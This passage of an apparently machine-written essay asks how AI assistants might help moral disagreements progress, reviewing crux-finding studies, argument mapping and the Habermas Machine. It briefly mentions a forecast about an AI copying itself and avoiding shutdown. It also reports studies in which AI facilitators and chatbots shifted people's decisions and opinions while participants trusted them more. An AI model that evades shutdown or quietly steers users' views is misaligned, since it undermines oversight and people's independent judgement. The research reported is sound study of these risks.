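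The best shared crux was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

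Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, because each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. One reason is that 2030 is a long way from 2100. Another is that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find one question that would settle much, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

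Some of the findings support Lewis. The questions that mattered most to the worried participants were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Answering one side's questions would often have left the other side unmoved. The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the worried participants thought about how often a more intelligent species has driven others to extinction. These assumptions look more like Fogelin's framing propositions than facts anyone could check by 2030.

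The search was still useful. The participants could state the other side's case, which is one of the five results worth having, and they learned that near-term economic effects, a popular topic in debates about AI, were not a strong crux. Scientists who have worked with their intellectual opponents report similarly mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of them described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

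### Can models find cruxes?

An assistant that looks for cruxes has to be good at spotting them. Dai and colleagues tested this by having eight models write a sub-question for each of 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Each sub-question had to have an answer within a particular 30-day period. Another AI system then found the answer and when it became known. If the betting price on the main question moved at that time, the sub-question had probably been informative.

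A market shows how the price moved after the answer that actually came, but not how it would have moved after the other one, so the researchers couldn't apply the VOI formula directly. Instead they compared the average price in the 24 hours before the answer, p, with the average in the 24 hours after, p′, and gave each sub-question the score

p′·log₂(p′/p) + (1−p′)·log₂((1−p′)/(1−p)).

This score is zero if the price stays the same, and it grows the more the price moves. If the price before the answer equals the average of the prices that might follow it, the expected score is exactly the VOI. Averaging the score over many sub-questions therefore gives a fair estimate of how informative a model's questions are.

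The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a random moment in the same period and 0.129 for picking the moment of the largest price movement with hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Even the best score is very small, and some of the movement must come from other news that arrived on the same day. The hindsight score is an unfair standard, since nobody could have foreseen some of the events behind the largest price movements.

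Newer models may well do better, because scores closely tracked general ability among the eight models. Other models also made more accurate forecasts when the researchers gave them Claude's sub-questions and the answers to them.

Small differences in wording mattered a great deal. One main question was whether, by the end of the year, anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. Claude asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and its question scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The charges came four days later, when bettors had already reacted, and its question scored 0.002 bits. An assistant in a moral conversation may likewise need to find the right wording as well as the right topic. "Do the pigs suffer?" and "Do these pigs suffer on their last day?" are about the same thing, but only the second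 led anyone to make a phone call.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked whether models know what their own answers depend on. They had models answer the same forecasting question many times, compared the answers in pairs, and treated the factual points on which the two disagreed as the model's real cruxes. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes in advance. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one prediction was that free throws might decide the game, but the forecasts differed over points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

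To compare the lists, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists. Across 59 basketball games, 13.4% of the groups did. When the researchers randomly shuffled the cruxes between the two lists, the figure rose to 39.2%. For 15 questions about politics, economics and other subjects, the figures were 39.9% before shuffling and 70.9% after. With three other families of models, the basketball figure was also lower before shuffling than after.

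The shuffled figure is the result one would expect by chance if both lists came from the same pool of questions. A result below it means that the models predicted one kind of crux while their answers depended on another, not that they would have done better by guessing. Vagueness explains only part of the difference, since asking for more specific predictions narrowed the gap by about a third. Reber and colleagues used mostly small models and counted every crux equally, so a model may have missed many minor cruxes and still named the important ones.

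The finding is still a reason not to rely on an assistant's own list of cruxes. If a user asks what the ethics of eating pork depends on, the assistant can immediately give a sensible list, but its own verdicts may depend on something else. It would be more reliable to have the model answer the ethical question itself several times and see where the answers differ. In the basketball study, five answers revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes that nine answers did. This method finds only the model's cruxes, so the assistant still has to ask the user about theirs.

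### Testing cruxes about values

In all three studies, the participants disagreed about forecasts, and their cruxes were mostly events or facts. None of the studies tested whether people or models can find a crux like the siblings', which is about whether a pig's future matters.

No future event or market price can show whether a painless death harms a pig, so researchers testing value cruxes could use people's own verdicts instead. They could ask people how confident they are that buying the pork is acceptable, and how confident they would be if they changed their minds about the proposed crux. Then they could randomly assign people to discuss either that crux or another consideration that sounds equally relevant. If the crux is real, people who change their minds about it should also change their verdicts, by roughly the amount they predicted. People who change their minds about the other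 consideration should mostly keep their original verdicts.

The researchers would also have to watch for people who reason backwards. A person who had already decided to give up pork might then announce that a pig's future matters, and it would look as if the crux had changed their verdict. Asking about the crux and the verdict at several points in the conversation would show which changed first. Even then, the test would only show that the verdict depends on the crux, not that anyone had changed their mind about the crux for a good reason.

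Reber and colleagues' method would need fewer changes, since a model can give a verdict on the pork as easily as a probability. Researchers could collect many answers to the same moral question, find the value judgements on which they differ, and check whether telling the model to assume one of those judgements changes its verdict. Reber and colleagues leave unresolved how to define a crux for open-ended requests such as reports and plans, which have no single number to disagree about. Much moral advice is also open-ended, as when a user asks how to live with a sister who won't eat at the same table.

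## The case for mapping the argument

An assistant that asks what a person's view depends on also has to remember the answer. The user who said that the argument about existence was not a crux might return to it twenty turns later, and the assistant might then answer it again. On one view, conversations loop because nobody records what each person has claimed, answered and conceded. The remedy is to keep a record, preferably as a map of which claims support or attack which others.

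### Keeping track of commitments

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a record of this kind in *Fallacies* (1970). According to course notes from McMaster University, Hamblin studied dialogues with strict rules, in which each speaker has a commitment store, a running list of the statements that the speaker has accepted. He hoped to explain fallacies such as begging the question as breaches of the rules.

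Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) summarises and extends it. Walton and Krabbe distinguish assertions from concessions. A speaker who asserts something must defend it if asked, while a speaker who concedes something only lets the other side use it. Suppose the user concedes, when the assistant asks, that a vet may hurt a dog to save its life. The assistant can now build on this concession, but it would be unfair to demand that the user prove it.

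People also need to be able to take things back. Krabbe notes that a discussion can resolve a dispute only if somebody retracts either a view or a doubt about it. But if people withdraw premises whenever they become inconvenient, nobody can build an argument. He therefore gives retractions consequences. In one example, Peter thinks the skating weather will hold because John told him that the almanac predicts it. Olga asks what good the almanac is, and Peter gives it up and cites the weather reports instead. Olga then has no reason to ask whether John is trustworthy, because John's word mattered only to the argument Peter dropped. Similarly, if the user gives up the argument about existence, the assistant can stop discussing whether farmers would keep pigs without customers.

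A commitment store also makes repetition easy to spot, and designers of formal dialogues often forbid speakers to restate anything already in their own store. Wells and Snaith (2022), in *Reconsidering RepStat Rules in Dialectical Games*, explain that this helps guarantee that a dialogue between computer programs will end. The ban suits people less well because they often have good reasons to repeat themselves. In 1997, for example, the BBC interviewer Jeremy Paxman asked the politician Michael Howard the same question at least twelve times because Howard kept failing to answer it. Wells and Snaith therefore propose running two sets of rules at once, a permissive one for people and a strict one mainly for machines. This seems right for moral conversations too. A user may say for the third time that pigs make no plans because nobody has answered the point, but the assistant doesn't have that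 reason to keep repeating that pigs have an interest in staying alive.

### A map of the pork conversation

A map adds to a list of commitments by showing which ones support or attack others. A map of the original conversation about the pigs, with McMahan's two replies added at the end, might contain seven claims.

1. It is fine to eat pork from these pigs.
2. There is nothing wrong with killing an animal painlessly after a good life. (Supports 1.)
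3. The pigs have an interest in staying alive. (Attacks 2.)
4. The pigs would not exist if nobody bought pork. (Supports 1.)
5. A pig makes no plans, so it loses nothing that matters by dying. (Attacks 3.)
6. Giving an animal its life does not entitle anyone to take it back. (Attacks the step from 4 to 1.)
7. People put their pets through painful treatment to save their lives, so an animal's future counts even if it makes no plans. (Attacks 5.)

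The assistant added claims 2 and 3 to the map in its opening reply, then only repeated them in its two later replies. We can therefore identify a looping turn by checking whether it adds a claim or relation to the map. The map also shows that nobody had challenged claim 5 or the step from claim 4 to claim 1 by the end of the conversation. The assistant could have done so using McMahan's replies.

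A turn can make progress without adding a new claim. If the user says, "I suppose I'd want the vet to treat my dog," that is a concession and should count as progress. Some turns are also hard to classify. In its second reply, the assistant said that the pigs "still" have an interest in staying alive, which a generous reader might record as an attack on the argument about existence. It should probably count as repetition, because the assistant gave no reason why that interest should defeat the argument, but two careful mappers could disagree.

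### Scoring a view against the arguments so far

A map can also show how well a view has fared. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2009), in *On degrees of justification*, does this by counting positions. A position marks every statement in the debate as true or false. It is coherent if it never accepts all the premises of an argument while rejecting the conclusion. The degree of justification of a thesis is then

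(coherent positions on which the thesis is true) ÷ (all coherent positions).

To apply this to the pork question, the mapper has to write out a whole argument. Suppose the sister argues that a pig loses something important by dying, that it is wrong to kill an animal for a meal if the animal loses something important, and that it is therefore wrong to kill these pigs for meat. These three statements can be true or false in eight combinations. The argument rules out the one in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The conclusion is true in four of the remaining seven, so its degree of justification is 57%, up from 50% before she gave the argument.

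Now she defends her first premise with two more statements: a vet may hurt a dog to save its life, and if so, a pig loses something important by dying. Of the 32 possible combinations, 24 are now coherent, and the conclusion is true in 14 of those, or 58%, so the score has hardly moved. But Betz also defines a conditional degree of justification, which counts only the positions that agree with certain statements, such as those the user has conceded. If the user accepts the principle about killing for a meal and agrees about the vet, only four coherent positions remain, and the conclusion is true in three of them, or 75%. If the user also accepts the step from dogs to pigs, the figure is 100%, and the user has to accept the conclusion or withdraw a concession.

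Repeating an argument doesn't change any of these scores, because the argument rules out the same combinations as before. The scores are therefore a second way to detect a loop.

However, these scores are a poor guide to the truth, because the basic formula counts every coherent position equally, so a premise nobody believes has as much influence as one everybody believes. Betz claims only that believing theses with high scores is rational insofar as it makes one's position more robust. In *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, he starts from people's own degrees of belief and treats each argument as a limit on how they can combine them. For example, someone who is 80% sure of each of the sister's original premises must be at least 60% sure that both are true, and so at least 60% sure of her conclusion.

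In *Debate Dynamics: How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs* (2012), Betz also used computer simulations to study whether controversy leads arguers towards truth and agreement. Simulations can show what would happen if people updated their positions by the model's rules, but an assistant's users may not follow those rules.

### Do new points change minds?

The case for mapping assumes that a conversation advances when somebody adds something new. Some early evidence for this comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta symbol and explains why. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They compared successful replies with unsuccessful ones that used similar words and responded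 to the same post.

The best single clue was that successful replies shared fewer content words (such as "pig" and "plan", as opposed to "the" and "of") with the original post, which suggests that they brought in new information or a new perspective. Successful replies also tended to be longer, use calmer language and include more links. A program using only the word overlap between a reply and the post could pick the successful reply from a pair 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

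Long exchanges rarely succeeded. Some back-and-forth was associated with a better chance of a delta, but only about one in 3,000 challengers who replied five times won one, and none of the 129 who replied more often did. People who argue for that long may mostly repeat themselves, or posters may stop arguing once they have changed their minds, which would leave only the stubborn ones in the long exchanges. Tan and colleagues do not claim to have found causes, and a delta does not show that the poster changed their mind for a good reason.

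### From conversation to map

Few people want to draw a map by hand while talking, so an assistant would have to do it automatically. Researchers call this argument mining, and it has four steps.

1. The system splits the text into claims and premises. If the user writes, "Look, these pigs wouldn't exist if nobody bought pork, so I can't see the problem," it should find a premise about existence and a claim that eating pork is fine, and discard "look".
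2. It decides whether each statement supports another, attacks it or does neither. Seven claims make 42 ordered pairs to check, and fifty make 2,450.
3. It merges paraphrases. If someone later writes "no bacon, no pigs", the system should recognise the argument about existence. In key point analysis, a common form of this step, the system matches a large number of comments to a short list of main points.
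4. It builds the graph, with the statements as points and the relations as arrows.

The third step matters most for detecting loops. The system can mistake a paraphrase for a new point, or delete a new point by merging it with one that sounds similar. For example, "a pig makes no plans" and "a pig can't look forward to anything" are different claims, because a pig that hears the feed bucket may look forward to dinner without making plans.

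Researchers usually grade these systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of what the system found that is correct) with recall (the share of what it should have found that it did find). A perfect score is 1, or 100 as a percentage. *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task* (2026) gives a historical baseline from FLAN-T5, a family of models Google released in 2022. On student essays, the smaller of two versions scored 45 at linking claims to the essay's main claim, and the larger scored 57.

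Later systems use more capable language models and make different mistakes. The system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) performed substantially better when the researchers gave it the correct pieces of text, so its main difficulty was finding where each claim begins and ends. The study required an exact match, which is stricter than a conversation needs. An assistant can map "these pigs wouldn't exist" correctly whether or not it includes the word "these".

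*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) points out that mistakes about support and attack carry over into the graph, which makes them more serious. In that study, generative language models outperformed older models trained specially for the task on a version of F1 that gives rare relations as much weight as common ones. This is encouraging for moral conversations, where attacks may be rare but important.

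*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) checked such labels by measuring how often speakers appeared to attack their own arguments. People seldom do this in a debate, so a system that finds many such attacks is probably misreading the debate. When the researchers only asked a model to label the relations, 17.75% of the attacks it found were by speakers on their own arguments. The figure fell to 7.17% when they also used the probabilities the model gave to each label. The simpler method often relied on surface wording. A model used that way might record a false contradiction between two of the user's sentences because "pigs" and "die" appear in them.

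### Can models reconstruct a moral argument?

In July 2026, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues published the most relevant test for a moral conversation, *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They took arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave twelve frontier models the premises of an argument and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. One example involves an imaginary experience machine that guarantees its user the greatest pleasure but cuts them off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. Refusing it is not irrational, so pleasure is not the only thing that is valuable in itself.

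The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. All of them were better at recovering premises than conclusions, and giving them the whole article instead of a paragraph hardly helped. The researchers wondered whether the models were refusing to engage with moral theories they had learned to resist, but when they read the reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had stayed on the task. The models lost marks because they often listed three to six conclusions when the grading called for one. They also split claims such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" in two, and the automatic grader then accepted neither half.

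The researchers retested five models with different instructions. Telling the models how many premises to find helped most, and raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Each model's best score was between 0.65 and 0.68, but choosing the best instructions for each model after seeing the results favors the models. When every model got the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. The instructions therefore explain much of the low scores, though probably not all.

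An assistant in a real conversation cannot use the most helpful instruction, because nobody can tell it how many premises the user has in mind. If it lists too many, the map will include claims the user never made. The benchmark may also overstate the models' ability. Removing the source text barely lowered their scores, and often raised them, so they were probably recalling well-known arguments from training. They could not do this with a half-formed argument that a user had just invented. It is also unclear how good a score of 0.66 is, because there are no human scores for comparison and the grader agreed only moderately with a person.

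### Two tools that keep a record

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a website that maps a conversation while it happens. A user discusses a topic with two language models, while a third moderates, requesting clarification of vague terms and making sure the user speaks at least once every three turns. A fourth model takes no part in the discussion but fills a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and an argument map.

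All 12 participants in a study found the system easy to use and agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives. This shows that people like the tool, but the study didn't compare it with an ordinary chatbot or measure whether participants reasoned better. One participant found that the models sometimes agreed too readily with the user. The instructions for the map cover claims and the premises that support them, but not attacks. In the pork conversation, such a map could show that the user had argued from the pigs' existence, but not that anyone had answered. The separate list of open questions partly makes up for this.

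Talk to the City works with many people's comments instead of one conversation. It groups the comments by topic and extracts claims, each with a supporting quotation. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that goes further. For each topic, a language model writes a statement that would divide the speakers as evenly as possible into those who agree and those who disagree, and explains why it put each speaker on their side. The developers call these statements cruxes, but a statement can divide a group without being something that would change anyone's conclusion, as "I own a dog" would in a debate about pork where half the people own dogs.

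The developers tried the prototype on essays about the future of AI and found two errors that could also spoil a map of a moral conversation. First, the system credited the researcher Katja Grace with the view that work on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment, but she had included it in a list of other people's opinions to address them. If a user wrote "farmers always tell me the pigs don't mind", the system could likewise attribute the farmers' view to the user. Users of the prototype could trace this error because the system kept the original quotation. Second, the system listed two versions of the same disagreement as separate cruxes because it had no step for merging duplicates.

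### What a map leaves out

People rarely state all their premises. Claim 5 moves from the fact that a pig makes no plans to the conclusion that it loses nothing that matters by dying. This follows only if no creature without plans loses anything that matters by dying, a premise the user did not state. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, calls such hidden commitments "dark-side" and thinks the other person can test for them by asking. An assistant could ask the user, "Do you think this is true of every creature that makes no plans?" The user might then think of a newborn baby and decide to change the argument.

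In some of Walton's formal games, when a player denies a hidden commitment, the rules move it to the open record, and the player may be unable to withdraw it. That would be a bad rule for a moral conversation, because the user may never have held the general principle. Forrai doubts that Walton's account explains how dialogue clarifies people's ideas, and thinks that people replace a view with one that keeps part of the old view and fits better with their other beliefs. If so, an assistant that supplies a missing premise is making a suggestion, and it should add the premise to the map only after the user accepts it.

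Another objection is that users won't read the map. Participants in the ArgsBase study asked for a more intuitive one, and one found the other parts of the panel easier to understand. Turkstra and colleagues warn that their system may overwhelm people who want quick advice. A defender of mapping can reply that users don't need to see the map. The assistant can keep it in the background, look for a claim that nobody has answered and reply to that. But then the user cannot correct the map, and the assistant may base twenty turns on a view the user only quoted. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to read parts of the map back in plain words: "You've given up the argument about existence, but we haven't settled whether a pig without plans loses anything. Is that right?"

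Experiences and emotions are the hardest things to map. One ChangeMyView poster thought that "be yourself" was useless advice. A commenter described pretending on dates to be the person they thought their date wanted, until parents, friends and finally a date persuaded them to stop. The poster awarded a delta. A map could record that the advice had helped at least one person, but that would leave out most of the story.

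Stories like this seem to matter. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) used a program to rate how story-like 963,253 ChangeMyView comments were. After adjusting for comment length and differences between users, the study found that a comment one standard deviation more story-like had about 57% higher odds of winning a delta. Earlier studies had found weaker effects or none. The result is a correlation, and stories can persuade without giving a good reason, so it does not prove that a map of premises misses good reasons. But an assistant that ignored stories would miss much of what people respond to.

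Defenders of mapping can reply that a story often contains a claim to examine. Suppose the user says, "I helped on a farm once, and the other pigs went quiet when we took one away." The assistant could ask what this showed the user. If the user says that pigs notice when one of them disappears, that is a new claim, and it matters to whether the remaining pigs suffer. If the user says they felt ashamed, the assistant can record the shame on the map and ask what it was about. If the user doesn't know, the assistant should leave the story on the map in the user's own words, without turning it into a premise the user never offered.

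## The case for seeking shared ground

A map of the arguments can show a family which claims about the pork nobody has answered, but the family may still have to decide whether to buy half a pig. On one view, a conversation like theirs makes progress when everyone can endorse a shared statement that includes the minority's objections. Working on the statement may also keep people from repeating their positions, because they have to explain what is wrong with the current draft.

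The best-known attempt to put this into practice is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe experiments with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, held that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

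### How the Habermas Machine works

Human mediators sometimes meet each party privately before proposing something everyone might accept. The Habermas Machine does this in writing, usually for groups of five, and each question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing down an opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
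3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It counts them by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting in which a statement that would beat every other one head to head always wins.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The people rank these themselves, and the same voting method selects the group's initial statement.
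6. Each person writes a private critique of the initial statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the people vote again. Finally, they choose between the initial statement and the best revised one.

Suppose the user, the sister and three other relatives use the system to decide about the half pig, and everyone except the sister wants to buy it. The initial statement might be "We should buy from this farm, because its pigs live well and die without fear." The sister's critique is that this leaves out the months of life the pigs lose. The revised statement might be "Most of us want to buy the pork. One of us thinks it is wrong to kill a healthy animal, however well it has lived. We all agree that we would not buy from a farm whose pigs die frightened." The sister could endorse this as a fair account of the family's views while still thinking the others are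 wrong.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. The mediators were amateurs, so professionals might have done better. This comparison also left out the critique stage, in which a minority can object.

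Other groups did write critiques, and they preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64–68% of their final choices. To check whether people simply liked whatever they had worked on longest, the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the machine never saw the critiques. Participants preferred the statements that took the critiques into account, which suggests that the critiques themselves had improved the result.

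The researchers also measured whether people moved closer together. Their index of group agreement is the gap between the percentages of the group on each side of a question. If four of five relatives favour buying the pork and one opposes it, the index is 80 − 20 = 60. On average, the index rose by about eight points. One person joining the larger side in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average rise was about the same as one person switching toward the larger side in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

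Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect, since agreement did not change in 75 groups whose 372 members rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. But the benefit may not depend on AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator had written the winning statement. The figures also don't show whether people changed their views for good reasons. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in about 30% of discussions and had not changed in about 60%.

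To check how the machine treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues used software that places a text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the two camps. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. The critiques raised the weight of its opinions from 0.29 in the initial statements to 0.36 in the revised ones, which was more than its proportional share. People's own views still tended to move towards the majority. The larger side grew in 29–32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20–26%.

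Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this could have been due to chance.

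Brexit may be the best guide to what would happen in a moral dispute where people have already heard the arguments and taken sides. The participants also had no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts. If all five relatives wrongly believed that the farm killed its pigs on site, the machine could help them agree on a false statement.

### Would people trust it too much?

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, which may have affected their judgments. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarises an objection by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that people may trust the system because it seems objective. That trust could rest on a misunderstanding of the system's design. Someone who accepts a statement because they think a computer is impartial may not realise that people at DeepMind chose how the system ranks statements and how to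 tune its models.

A later experiment with a different kind of mediator gives this worry some support. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three discuss how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. In the larger of two studies, 675 people held five-minute discussions with and without an AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred having one, mostly saying that it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation became no more equal. The facilitators also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where this happened.

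These facilitators were ordinary chatbots that were given instructions and joined a live conversation, so the study provides little evidence about how well the Habermas Machine finds agreement. It does show that people can feel well served by a mediator that is influencing their decision. To test Cohen and Kugelberg's objection more directly, researchers would need to show people identical statements and tell some of them that a person wrote the statements.

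The machine's developers accept part of the criticism. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest showing participants the rankings the system predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes. If the system had wrongly predicted that the sister cared only about suffering, she could correct it before it counted her simulated vote. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) similarly draws on the machine's critics to argue that endorsement is not enough and that people must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them.

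### Endorsement without argument

The second model learned to predict which statements people would rank highly, not to recognise whether a statement answers an objection. All five relatives could endorse the revised statement about the pork even though the user never explained why a pig's lack of plans matters and the sister never said what she thinks of the argument about existence.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), objects that the machine replaces deliberation with a search for wording people can agree on. Participants never speak to one another, and the 2024 study did not measure whether they came to respect one another more. Sætra thinks the friction the machine removes is often how people discover what the other side values. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly complains that the design leaves people only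 to write opinions and rate statements.

Some critics add that the machine misrepresents Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and denies that Habermas wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Habermas agreed that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post relaying a German newspaper report.

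In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that private writing has advantages. People may be more honest when nobody can judge them, and a thousand people could all send in opinions even though they couldn't all talk to one another. In surveys after the original experiments, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. The team also uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A group statement can therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and become the agenda for the next discussion.

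This is a good answer to the charge that the machine hides disagreement, and a statement of this kind comes close to meta-consensus. It is a weaker answer to the charge about reasons. Naming the open question makes progress only if somebody then discusses it, and the machine's procedure ends with a vote. Tessler and colleagues warn that in very large groups, aiming for endorsement could lead to bland statements with little substance. Designers could reduce this risk by also rewarding statements that say exactly where the group disagrees, but that would not satisfy those who think convergence is the wrong aim.

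### When the majority can outvote an objection

The finding that minorities had their fair share of influence is an average over many groups. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the voting rule, the Schulze method, does not guarantee a fair share in any particular group. It favours majorities, so it can override a large minority's strong objection to satisfy a majority's slight preference.

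Suppose ten villagers are discussing whether to serve pork at a fair, and the model writes 100 statements. Ninety-nine are neutral, and one mocks vegetarians. Six villagers slightly prefer the mocking statement, while the other four, who are vegetarians, prefer any neutral one. If the villagers don't care which neutral statement they get, the Schulze method treats the 99 as copies of one option, and the mocking statement wins by six votes to four. DeepMind chose the method partly because it ignores copies, which prevents similar statements from splitting the vote.

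Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, a concept that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition a power of veto in proportion to its size. A coalition can block a statement if there is a set of other statements that all its members prefer to it, and if

(share of all statements in that set) > 1 − (share of all people in the coalition).

The four vegetarians are 40% of the villagers, so they can block any statement if they all prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it. They prefer 99% of the alternatives to the mocking statement, so they can block it. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

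A simple procedure finds such a statement. With ten people and eleven statements, each person in turn strikes out the remaining statement they like least, and the group adopts the last one left. For large populations, the researchers use random samples of people and statements and allow a small margin of error, ε. They prove that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the population and grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many statements and questions. They also prove that no other method could do substantially better in the worst case.

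They then tested several voting rules on voters simulated by a language model. They scored each winning statement by the share of voters they would have to leave out of every coalition before no coalition could block it. Zero is the best score. On abortion, the average score was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.011 for the Schulze method and 0.061 for a statement picked at random. So the Schulze method usually did well, at least with simulated voters. The case for changing it is that it might go badly wrong in some groups.

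The veto has its own weakness, because its protection depends on which statements the model writes. If 70 of the 100 statements mocked vegetarians, the four villagers might prefer only the 30 neutral ones to any mocking one, which is too few to block it. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. Their remedy is also compatible with the machine's design. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe the voting rule as adjustable and mention an earlier version of the system in which they tried very different rules, including weighing everyone equally and considering only the most dissatisfied person.

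### When only one person is there

An assistant talking to one user can still write a draft and ask for objections. After ten turns about the pork, it might say: "You think a painless death deprives a pig of nothing that matters. Your sister thinks it deprives the pig of months of good life. You both think this farm treats its pigs well. What have I got wrong?" If the user replies that the pig does lose something, but too little to matter, the conversation has made progress, because the user's position is now about how much the loss matters.

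The vote works less well with only one voter, because the statement that wins the most endorsement is then whatever the user most likes to hear. The assistant needs to consider the sister's likely objections, but it can only guess at them. In the 2024 study, a small model trained on people's actual rankings predicted their preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model of the time. Newer models may be better at this, but they still need information about the person.

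Chooi and colleagues asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement on abortion without telling it anything about the voters. When the simulated voters were politically mixed, the statement scored 0.01, where lower is better. When they were all conservative, it scored 0.28, which was worse than the 0.18 for a statement chosen at random. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered the score to 0.11. An assistant should therefore ask what the user's sister has said before it writes a sentence on her behalf, and should present that sentence as a guess. It can also borrow the idea of the veto by asking the user, "Which part of this would your sister cross out first?"

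The 2026 defence of the machine also proposes that AI could coach people individually, helping them clarify their views before they meet as a group. But Tessler and colleagues warn that the rapport built in such conversations adds to the risk of manipulation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six leading models, and found that the models substantially influenced the participants' opinions. Monti, who applies Habermas's ethics to chatbots, objects that this influence goes only one way, whereas it would be mutual between two people trying to understand each other.

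In a group, people can object when a statement misrepresents their view, but the sister isn't there to object in a private conversation, and the user may not notice if the assistant has made her view sound weaker than it is. The surest check is for the user to show her the statement. If she agrees that it describes her view accurately, the user has understood her, even if the family still can't agree about the pig.

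## The case for an assistant that argues back

The user can describe the sister's view accurately but has never had to answer it. Some philosophers think people understand their own moral views only after defending them against a serious opponent. An assistant could be that opponent, but the assistant in the original conversation about the pigs never took that role, so the user had no reason to improve on their first arguments.

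### Mill's reasons

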